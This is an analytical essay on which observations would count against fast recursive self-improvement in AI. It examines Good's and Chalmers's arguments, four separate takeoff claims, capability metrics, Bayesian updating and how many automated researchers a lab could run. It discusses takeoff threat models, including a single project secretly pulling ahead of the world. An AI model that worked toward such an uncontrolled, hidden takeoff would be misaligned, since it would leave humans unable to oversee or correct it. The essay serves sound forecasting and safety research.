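# What Observations Would Count as Evidence Against Fast Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

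## What exactly does the claim of fast recursive self-improvement say?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more in turn. Some researchers expect that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation will build a better successor sooner than the last one did, and AI will far exceed human capability within months. A rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within about a year or less is called a fast takeoff, or hard takeoff. Other researchers expect AI to help AI research much as better computers helped chip design, without explosive growth. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people on both sides use the same words for several different claims, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

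### Good's argument and its premises

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had been built by then, so his date was wrong, but this didn't test the argument, which is about what happens after such a machine exists.

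The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into explicit premises. Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one about as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly rearranged, the premises are these:

1. People will build human-level AI.
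2. They will build it by a method that they can extend, so AI+ will follow.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design AI, so AI+ will lead to AI++.
4. No obstacle keeps the designers, human or artificial, from using the abilities they have.

The first premise sets a rather low bar for human-level AI, since an average human could not do much AI research. The loop requires a stricter standard, under which a human-level AI can do the work of a skilled human AI researcher at equal or lower cost.

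The second premise is not trivial, because improving a method that produces human-level intelligence may not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers remarks that biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not yield geniuses. Copying a human brain into software might have the same limitation, since a more exact copy would not be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train for longer.

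The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, a machine that exceeds its designer by some margin can design a machine that exceeds itself by a comparable margin, and so on. The thesis can fail even if every machine improves on its designer. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total of only about 21%, so machines become more intelligent without an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) criticises this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, holding that the argument relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion does not follow "unquestionably",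 contrary to Good. New ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run into a bottleneck, an input such as chips for experiments that limits progress however plentiful the other inputs become. Chalmers grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but replies that modest differences in design ability among humans, say between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to make enormous differences in what they design.

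The fourth premise makes the claim harder to test. Chalmers attaches it to all the others as the phrase "absent defeaters", and the defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He adds that a defeater cannot be just anything that prevents the outcome, because the conclusion would then be nearly empty. But he admits that the boundary is blurry and that resource limits could fall on either side of it. If a human-level system stalled for lack of chips, a defender could reply that it had the ability but circumstances got in the way, while a sceptic could reply that a system which needs chips it cannot get never had the ability. They would have to agree beforehand whether a chip shortage counts as a defeater.

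The four premises do not imply that improvement will be fast. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Fast improvement needs a further argument, usually that the machines doing the design work run faster as computers improve. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. In his version, computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once machines do that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the entire series fits into four years. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but perhaps far above the human level.

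Yudkowsky also popularised the name "recursive self-improvement". In blog posts of December 2008 he gave it a narrow meaning, "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", and compared it to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same sum each year, so the total is y = mt. An investor who reinvests it gets growth in proportion to what is already there, dy/dt = my, which is exponential. Human brains have stayed the same while technology grew exponentially. If the technology now improves the brains that produce it, Yudkowsky reasoned, the curve should become steeper than exponential or else die out. A compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) that optimises itself, for example, gets faster only once, and Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stopped improving. He saw only an "extremely narrow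 soft-takeoff keyhole" between a flat line and an explosion, or "FOOM", which the economist Robin Hanson disputed at the time. This narrow gap makes Yudkowsky's version more open to counterevidence than Good's. Several years of moderate acceleration, with AI doing the research, would count against Yudkowsky's version but hardly against Good's.

### Four claims under one name

Three papers from 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to mean that years of advances happen in months or less. Field, Douglas and Krueger, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, use it for exponential growth that past some point sustains itself without human intervention.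 It helps to distinguish four claims.

Claim (a) is that AI speeds up AI research. If it is true, researchers should get more done with AI tools than without them, and AI should take over a growing share of the work. That share has grown. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become, which needs to be measured separately. Claim (a) also doesn't depend on the other three claims. For example, chip designers have long used better chips to run better design tools, and this loop has not led to explosive progress.

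Claim (b) is that AI progress keeps getting faster even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. The ideal evidence for it would be a period in which a company's progress sped up while its staff and chips stayed level. AI companies keep buying chips, so for now researchers have to estimate how much of the progress comes from those purchases. Claim (b) requires (a) to be true and the effect to be strong enough that, roughly, a 1% improvement in the technology raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calculation, from September 2026, found that the effect was below that threshold but strengthening, so by their figures (a) is true today and (b) is not.

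Claim (c) is that years of progress take place in months or less. Chan and colleagues note that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Jumps in capability that used to separate yearly generations of models would then arrive every month or two. Claim (c) presupposes (a), and most people who hold it also hold (b), but (b) does not imply (c), because acceleration that sustains itself can still be slow. If one doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes 2% less time than the one before, the tenth still takes ten months. Claim (c) could also be true without (b). Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A workforce like that might raise the pace tenfold for a year and then exhaust the easy discoveries.

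Claim (d) is that one project leaves all the others behind in days or weeks. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of an AI going from below human to beyond human in less than a week. If the claim is right, the leader's systems should pull away while the runner-up's stay about where they were. The claim assumes a very fast form of (c) and also locality, meaning that improvements stay inside the project that made them. Yudkowsky defended locality on the grounds that the designs of AI projects at the time had too little in common for any project to use another's internal improvements. Speed and locality are separate questions. In the comments on the 2008 blog post *what i think if not why*, someone described a two-year takeoff in which the world might spot the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. The reply was that such a takeoff could still be local, since secrets have been kept for two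 years before. Another commenter thought that a longer takeoff would make it more likely that a second project was doing the same thing.

Suppose three companies automate their research within a few months of one another. Each reproduces the others' advances within weeks, and over the following year all three make ten years' progress. Claim (d) is then false, while (a) and (c) are true. If staff and chips stayed level while the pace kept rising, (b) is true as well. It would therefore be a serious mistake to take the absence of a runaway leader as good news about takeoff in general. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat each new report of AI-written code, which bears on (a), as equally strong evidence for (d). Evidence against (a) would count against all four claims, because the other three depend on it.

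### Four measures of progress

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More of it generally makes a model more capable, even without new ideas. Rising capability alone therefore cannot establish (b), because the developer may have bought more chips. Expanding the supply of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once. For this reason, most arguments for a fast takeoff concern a software-only takeoff, one driven by better algorithms, data and training methods with little or no growth in the stock of chips.

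*Algorithmic efficiency* measures the contribution of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles if a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They add that a fuller account would look at what models can do beyond predicting text, and at whether the savings depend on model size.

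The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is a single score for a model's capability that the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Epoch uses overlaps between the benchmarks to place easy and hard tests on one scale, which stays useful after models master any single test. A model with capability C has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. At C = D the expected score is 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so twenty points correspond to about fourteen months of progress. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so a straight line on a chart of ECI over time means that the odds are growing exponentially. Whether progress "accelerates" therefore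 depends partly on whether one plots ECI or the odds.

The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task at which an AI succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert, not the AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because long tasks are scarce. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer.

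The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Acceleration is harder to judge, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Cotra puts the doubling at a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at every four months. Some of that difference may be real acceleration, and some may come from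 how the horizons are measured. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025 Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in academia. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of compute. The doubts were therefore mainly about how far and how fast the process would go, which (b) and (c) cover. Academics were more sceptical than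 company researchers. Company staff attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections fail from inside the companies, while sceptics said that companies beholden to investors have reason to exaggerate. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the share of all researchers who take the idea seriously could well be lower. The interviews are also more than a year old and predate most of the rise in AI-written code.

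## How can anything count against a claim that cannot be proved impossible?

People who expect a fast takeoff sometimes defend only the claim that one is possible, which no observation can refute. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in the 1930s. No number of black ravens can disprove the statement that white ravens exist, because a white one may live where nobody has looked. Popper called such statements strictly existential, meaning that they assert that something exists without limiting where or when. "A fast takeoff will happen at some time" has the same form. If AI took over all AI research tomorrow and nothing dramatic followed for ten years, a takeoff could still begin later.

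### Is there a law against it?

Scientists usually rely on a law when they call something impossible. Perpetual motion was one of Popper's examples. Physicists need not examine each design for a machine that runs forever without fuel, because the conservation of energy rules out all of them. One working machine would refute the law, but it has survived so many tests that physicists trust it over any inventor's claim. A similar law about self-improving AI would settle the dispute.

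Physics limits computation. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy could perform about 10⁵¹ operations per second. These limits are extremely remote. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that fundamental physics would allow 10⁴⁰ arithmetic operations a year on Earth. If simulating a human brain takes 10²³ operations a year, that is enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or about twelve million for every person alive. Erdil and Besiroglu could not think of any plausible way for such a limit to stop growth early.

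Intelligence might also have limits that come from its complexity rather than from physics. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, compares them to Dunbar's number, the observed limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. Such a limit could matter, but nobody knows where it would be. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to it, but also little reason to think that it must be far above them.

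Even a known ceiling would say little about speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has a theorem about improvement that comes in separate rounds. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, the time needed to go from one AI system to the successor it helped to build, and let ΔAₙ be the capability gained in that round. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- ΣTₙ converges, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and
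- ΣΔAₙ grows without bound.

Any physical ceiling violates the condition on ΣΔAₙ, so a literal singularity cannot happen, but a fast takeoff doesn't require unlimited growth. Suppose that each round doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Capability then reaches a ceiling of 32 times the starting level in a little over 23 months, and a ceiling of about a thousand times in ten rounds, which take just under 24 months. If every round takes 12 months instead, the thousandfold rise takes ten years. In this example, the length of the takeoff depends much more on the generation times than on the ceiling.

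*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes tests on real data, such as electric power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, to tell runaway growth from bounded growth. Its definition of a singularity requires infinite capability, so ruling out a singularity would not rule out ten years' progress in a single year.

Some results in the theory of computation look more like the law against perpetual motion. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checking program that always finishes can accept every real improvement to an AI and never accept a false one. The proof uses a proposed update whose behaviour depends on the checker's decision, so the checker must sometimes accept a bad update or reject a good one. The result also holds for checkers that use randomness with a bounded rate of error. It doesn't hold if the checker has a finite, known number of proposals to consider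 and judges each by a bounded evaluation, because it can then try them all. But a fast takeoff does not require a perfect checker. AI has improved even though human research teams adopt some bad ideas and miss some good ones.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another result, in which Zenil shows that, under certain assumptions, language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they also build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. This would be a serious problem for an AI that only reread its own writing, but an AI that runs experiments gets outside information from each one. So none of these results rules out fast takeoff the way conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion.

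### Lowering the probability

Without such a law, a sceptic can still look for observations that make the claim less probable. The strength of an observation as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. An observation with a ratio far below 1 is strong evidence against the claim, and one with a ratio near 1 is hardly evidence at all.

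Take the claim that full automation of AI research brings a takeoff within 18 months. That is a little longer than "fast" usually means, but it matches a well-known model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence in this model first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Suppose someone gives the claim a 40% probability. A company then fully automates its research, and 18 months later outside observers have reported no takeoff.

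If the claim is true, this silence is unlikely but not impossible. The automation may have left out some essential part of the work, a government may have stopped the project, or the company may have hidden its results. Let the probability be 0.15. If the claim is false, silence is likely but not certain, since observers may raise a false alarm when, say, a large purchase of chips produces a jump in capability. Let that probability be 0.7. The new probability of the claim is then

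(0.40 × 0.15) / (0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5%.

The likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21. Someone who started at 80% would end at 46% after the same observation, and someone who started at 5% would end at about 1%. They would still disagree, but all of them should lower their estimates substantially. The result applies only to the claim as stated. The other 87.5% includes futures in which the takeoff comes after five years, so a person could drop the 18-month version and still expect a slower one.

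A different kind of silence could be nearly worthless. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each row starts from the same 40%.

| What observers see | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff 18 months after full automation | 0.15 | 0.70 | 12.5% |
| No takeoff 6 months after full automation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 37% |
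| No takeoff in 18 months while AI does half the research | 0.69 | 0.70 | just under 40% |
| No visible takeoff in 18 months at a company that publishes nothing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 33% |
| No takeoff in 18 months after confirmed automation, with plenty of chips | 0.03 | 0.90 | 2% |

Six months is too short a wait because even in Bostrom's model, intelligence would not yet have doubled. When AI does only half the research, the claim makes no prediction, so the lack of a takeoff is barely evidence against it. The lack of a takeoff is most informative when outsiders have confirmed the automation and the company has enough chips, because those conditions rule out the explanations that made up most of the 0.15.

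A second period of 18 months without a takeoff should count as much as the first only if it is a fresh test. In that case, multiplying by 0.21 again would take the probability from 12.5% down to 3%. But if the automation left out something essential in both periods, the claim's defenders would have expected no takeoff in the second just as much as the sceptics, and the probability should hardly move.

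### When absence of evidence counts

The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to work out when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Failing to see something counts against its existence if we would be more likely to see it if it existed than if it didn't, and counts heavily if we would almost certainly see it if it existed. An empty net is good evidence that a pond has no large fish, but no evidence about small ones if the mesh is wide.

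This answers one of the oldest objections to fast takeoff. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is a 2011 list of objections and replies on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people expect a takeoff. One objection, from Rodgers, compares the singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying that if it were there, we would have seen it by now. The listed reply is just "Not true." A better reply is that no AI in 2011 could do AI research, so nobody should have expected to see a takeoff by then whether or not the claim was true, and the absence of a takeoff had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

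*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the objection at greater length. It argues that no architecture had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years after Good's paper. The usual answer is that AI had not yet reached the critical level, but *Humanity in the Age of AI* rejects this because model performance had followed smooth scaling laws without any break. The usual answer is clearly right for most of those sixty years. It becomes less convincing as AI does more of the research, because the claim then predicts more, which makes a lack of acceleration more surprising.

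The same reasoning constrains people who expect a takeoff. Yudkowsky, who is one of them, calls the rule conservation of expected evidence. For a claim H and an observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

So the probability a person gives a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the example above, silence has a probability of 48% and lowers the probability of the claim from 40% to 12.5%. A report of a takeoff has a probability of 52%, so it must raise the probability of the claim to about 65% for the weighted average to remain 40%. The report does not raise it further because false alarms are fairly common.

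Suppose someone who puts the probability of fast recursive self-improvement at 40% says that a clear acceleration in AI progress next year would raise their estimate to 50%, and thinks there is a one in three chance of seeing it. If the year passes without an acceleration, they have to lower their estimate to 35%. They cannot treat acceleration as support and its absence as neutral. The drop is smaller than the rise would have been because they thought acceleration was unlikely. If they had been confident of it, its absence would have lowered their estimate more.

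The priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631 how witch trials broke this rule. An accused woman's fear in prison counted as proof of guilt, and so did her lack of fear. A believer in fast takeoff would make the same mistake by taking rapid progress as evidence that an explosion has begun and slow progress as evidence that one is coming.

But opposite observations can sometimes support the same claim if something else differs between them. Global warming should raise temperatures in Europe, but it could lower them if it diverts the Gulf Stream. Someone can fairly predict both if they also measure the Gulf Stream. Similarly, a defender who treats a chip shortage as one of Chalmers's defeaters has to say beforehand how many chips would be enough. If there are enough and progress still doesn't speed up, the defender has to accept that this counts against the claim.

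### Who has to make the case?

The 40% used so far is only an example, and Thorstad thinks the starting probability should be much lower. He grants that his reasons for doubt do not show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on its advocates. Advocates claim that intelligence will grow at an exponential or even faster rate until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Thorstad calls this claim extraordinary, meaning it has a low prior probability. Advocates therefore need to show more than that such growth is possible or that existing evidence fails to rule it out.

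Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a claim from a probability of 40% to even odds, but a claim that starts at 2% needs a ratio of 49. People who disagree about the burden of proof mostly disagree about the starting probability, and they can still agree on how strongly each later observation counts for or against the claim.

Thorstad's main reason for starting low is that fast growth usually does not last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off. For the same reason, Thorstad is unimpressed by Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. At most, the comparison shows that returns were large early in computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The argument for fast self-improvement requires returns to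 stay large through many rounds of improvement.

His critics reply that he relies on the wrong history. A commenter on a *Summary* of his paper pointed to research in which economic growth over the very long run was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rose as the economy grew. If so, continued acceleration would not be extraordinary. The commenter admitted this doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, but thought a large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising in such an economy.

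Jaime Sevilla made a related argument in the discussion of Harris's *Summary* (2024), another overview of the paper. Sevilla wrote that in standard growth models, growth becomes hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns to research, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He also denied that growth had been accelerating for most of history, arguing that the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential, at a constant rate. Ryan Greenblatt replied that moving from slower to faster growth over time sounds very much like acceleration.

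The population forecast supports Thorstad up to a point, since a curve that fitted the past was badly wrong about the future. But population growth slowed while the world was getting richer, because people did not keep having more children as they got richer. If companies can turn revenue into more AI workers, as Sevilla's argument assumes, the comparison with AI is weaker. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* appeals to a broader record, in which some limit has stopped every recursive process in the Earth's history from spiralling completely out of control, although AI could be the first exception. This record is a reason to expect some limit, but not to expect a low one. All these histories are loose analogies, and none justifies a starting probability close to 0 or 1.

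In the same discussion, RobertM asked what evidence, short of a takeoff itself, would ever convince Thorstad. The question is fair, because a burden of proof that no evidence could meet is as bad as an unfalsifiable claim. RobertM also conceded that humans not having set off rapid self-improvement yet is evidence that doing so may take a few decades from the invention of computers. Some possible observations ought to make a sceptic more confident in the claim before any takeoff. For instance, a company might automate its research and see its progress keep speeding up with staff and chips held level, which would be far more probable if the claim were true.

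In a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a user called antigonus separated criticisms that show an explosion to be unlikely from those that only undermine the arguments for it. Undermining an argument takes away the support it gave, which returns the claim to its starting probability but no lower. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's Turing comparison only undermines an argument, so it isn't evidence that returns will fall. His point that fast growth usually stops is a reason to think an explosion unlikely.

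### The enhanced-humans test

People who expect a takeoff have had to answer RobertM's question too. In an early exchange on LessWrong, someone asked what evidence could convince a believer that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The believer saw no reason to think intelligence stops being useful as it increases, but could easily imagine evidence that it does. For example, a human with processors built into the brain, or a biologically enhanced human, might be ten times smarter by practical measures and yet no more usefully intelligent than Isaac Newton or John von Neumann.

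This is a good answer because the result could go either way, and one result would count against Chalmers's third premise, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design AI. If much smarter people designed AI no better than the best scientists do, the premise would be doubtful just above the human level, where the self-improvement loop has to start.

This test has problems, though. "Smarter by practical measures" has to mean something other than usefulness in research, or the outcome contradicts itself. The measures would have to be tests of memory, speed or reasoning that predict research ability among ordinary people but not among enhanced ones. The test would also take too long. RobertM suggested that selecting embryos for intelligence could, within a single generation, produce people smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but they would still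 need decades to grow up and do research. By then progress in AI may have settled the question.

A failure would also leave one route to takeoff open. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists speed, copying and coordination as advantages that digital minds have over equally intelligent brains. A million copies of an AI no smarter than von Neumann might still transform AI research. So a failure would be evidence against a takeoff driven by greater intelligence, but much weaker evidence against one driven by a very large workforce. If enhanced humans turned out to be far more useful, the believer's case would gain support, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

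### Is the hypothesis unfalsifiable?

Popper's problem applies to claims without dates or conditions, and the four claims about recursive self-improvement differ in how easily one can add them.

Claim (a), that AI speeds up AI research, can be tested now by comparing how quickly researchers do similar work with and without AI tools. The comparison takes weeks or months. A negative result would be immediate evidence against the claim, but only for the tools in use at the time.

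Claim (b), that progress keeps getting faster even when outside inputs stop growing, is harder to test while companies keep buying more chips. It is also the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because a defender can always say that AI has not yet contributed enough for the process to sustain itself. Anyone who wants (b) to be refutable has to specify how much of the research AI must do and within how many rounds acceleration should appear.

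Claim (c), that years of progress take place in months or less, can be tested once someone adds a condition and a deadline, as in the 18-month example. Until the condition is met, the absence of such rapid progress tells us very little about whether the claim is true.

Claim (d), that one project leaves the others behind in days or weeks, is the one that could be refuted soonest after its condition was met. If a company had a fully automated research team and a rival was still keeping up six months later, that would be strong evidence against the claim in that case. Both (c) and (d) are falsifiable in principle, but the informative observations may come very late, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to use them.

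The charge is fairer against people who change claims when one of them fails. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained of a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI will grow but its growth need not accelerate or take it far beyond humans. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. He is right, but holding a weaker claim is not itself a fault. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable but still finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety. A person can reasonably give up (d) and keep (c), as long as they admit the loss rather than say that (c) was all they ever meant.

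Dates alone don't help much if they are far away. In the comments on lukeprog's list, Shmi wrote that a prediction several decades ahead, with no clear milestones on the way, is equivalent to a wild guess, citing a 1966 radio programme's prediction of weather control by 2000. Another commenter, magfrump, offered milestones for general AI, including programs that understand ordinary language, learn new skills and fix bugs automatically. A third, orthonormal, objected that a self-improving AI might start without some of these abilities and add them later. That may be true, but if a takeoff is just as likely without a milestone as with it, neither reaching nor missing the milestone is evidence about whether a takeoff will happen. Both sides would have to agree on the milestones before either knows which ones AI will reach.

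## What if a human-level system did not speed up its own development?

A reader on LessWrong once asked what data could surprise people who expect explosive self-improvement. One commenter suggested a proof that AI is impossible in principle, though such proofs are very hard to find. The commenter also said it would be evidence against a hard takeoff if someone built an AI at or slightly above human intelligence and it did not go on to improve itself, or not by enough to change the world drastically.

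Whether a human-level system speeds up its own development is the natural test, because Good's argument begins with machines that can design machines at least as well as people can. But the commenter did not say what the AI would have to be good at, what it would cost to run, how many copies there would be or how long to wait. Depending on those details, a failure to speed up could be almost no evidence against fast recursive self-improvement, or nearly conclusive evidence.

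### One researcher among thousands

Suppose a company with 2,000 AI researchers builds one system that does the work of one more. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the company now moves 0.05% faster, and a year's progress arrives a little over four hours early, which is too small a difference to measure. People who expect a takeoff would predict no measurable speedup just as confidently as people who don't, so observing none has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

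Because a computer doesn't sleep, the system could work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and do the work of about four researchers. If it also thought ten times as fast, it would do the work of about 42. The year's progress would then arrive about a week early, which is still too little to notice. The system would have to run extremely fast or in a great many copies to have a visible effect.

*Why AI may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, assumes a much more capable AI than this, one that matches all the world's AI researchers working together, and still finds no explosion. Such an AI would produce new insights at the same rate as those researchers, which has not been explosive. In the essay's example, AI research begins in 2000 and reaches this point in 2080, so the AI's software embodies 80 years of the field's work. Each year the AI adds one more year's worth of work, a return of 1/80, or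 1.25%. At that rate the quality of its software doubles in about 55 years (the essay gives 58).

The argument is right about the starting pace. The 55 years, however, come from measuring progress in years of work, so that the eighty-first year can add only an eightieth to the total. The field has progressed much faster in algorithmic efficiency, with the training compute needed to match GPT-2 halving about every nine months. An AI equal to the whole field would at first halve that compute in nine months too, or in half that time if human researchers kept working and the two efforts added up. It might be somewhat slower, because the field kept up its pace with more researchers and chips every year. Either way, this would be rapid progress but not a takeoff, which requires later halvings to take much less time than early ones.

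One commenter under the essay argued that an AI that gets 1.25% better in its first year would also be better at improving itself, so it would grow by 2.5% the next year and 6% the year after, and double within five years. This arithmetic is wrong. If the AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability, a 1.25% improvement raises its growth to only about 1.27% in the second year, and its first doubling takes 40 years.

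Other replies were better. Human researchers get tired and bored, and they can hold only a few things in mind at once. The world's AI researchers also do not work as a team, whereas copies of one AI would probably share the same goals and could trust one another completely. Above all, an AI equal to the whole field could soon surpass it by running on more or faster computers, even before improving its own design.

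Several people in the same discussion pointed out limits to what copies and speed can achieve. One person with a hundred days will usually achieve more than a hundred people with one day each, because much of the work has to happen in order. Thinking faster doesn't help with a problem that is too hard for the thinker, and an AI that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for its experiments. If the first human-level AI needs specialised hardware worth millions of dollars, it can copy itself only to places that have such hardware.

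*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a company with the same total compute as today's leading AI companies but fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with a huge, fast automated workforce to make far more. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is a reasonable argument for some speed-up, but it doesn't show how large the speed-up would be. Today's companies have organised their work around their current ratio of researchers to chips, and a large change in either direction could hurt them. Losing nine tenths of the staff may well slow progress more than a tenfold increase would speed it up.

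### What the test would have to specify

The AI has to be able to do the whole job of a skilled AI researcher, because being able to do half of it is worth much less than it sounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks, all of which somebody has to do. If a company has L human researchers and AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited copies of the AI cannot raise the company's research output above that of

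L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

human researchers. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. An AI that can do half the tasks therefore raises output less than sixfold, however many copies the company runs. At 90% of the tasks the ceiling is about 370 times the human staff. So if a system that could do half the work failed to set off a takeoff, that would tell us very little about one that could do nearly all of it.

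In this model, adding more researchers doesn't make up for lower quality either. Tadepalli objects that the usual growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same worry applies to an AI that writes excellent code but has poor judgement about what to try. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post about the opposite question, treats pure coding ability as a weak signal for this reason. It predicts that research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, will be the main limit after full automation. A fair test would have to measure research taste as well as coding ability.

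The number of copies a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Chan and colleagues apply the method to AI research. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily tokens by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

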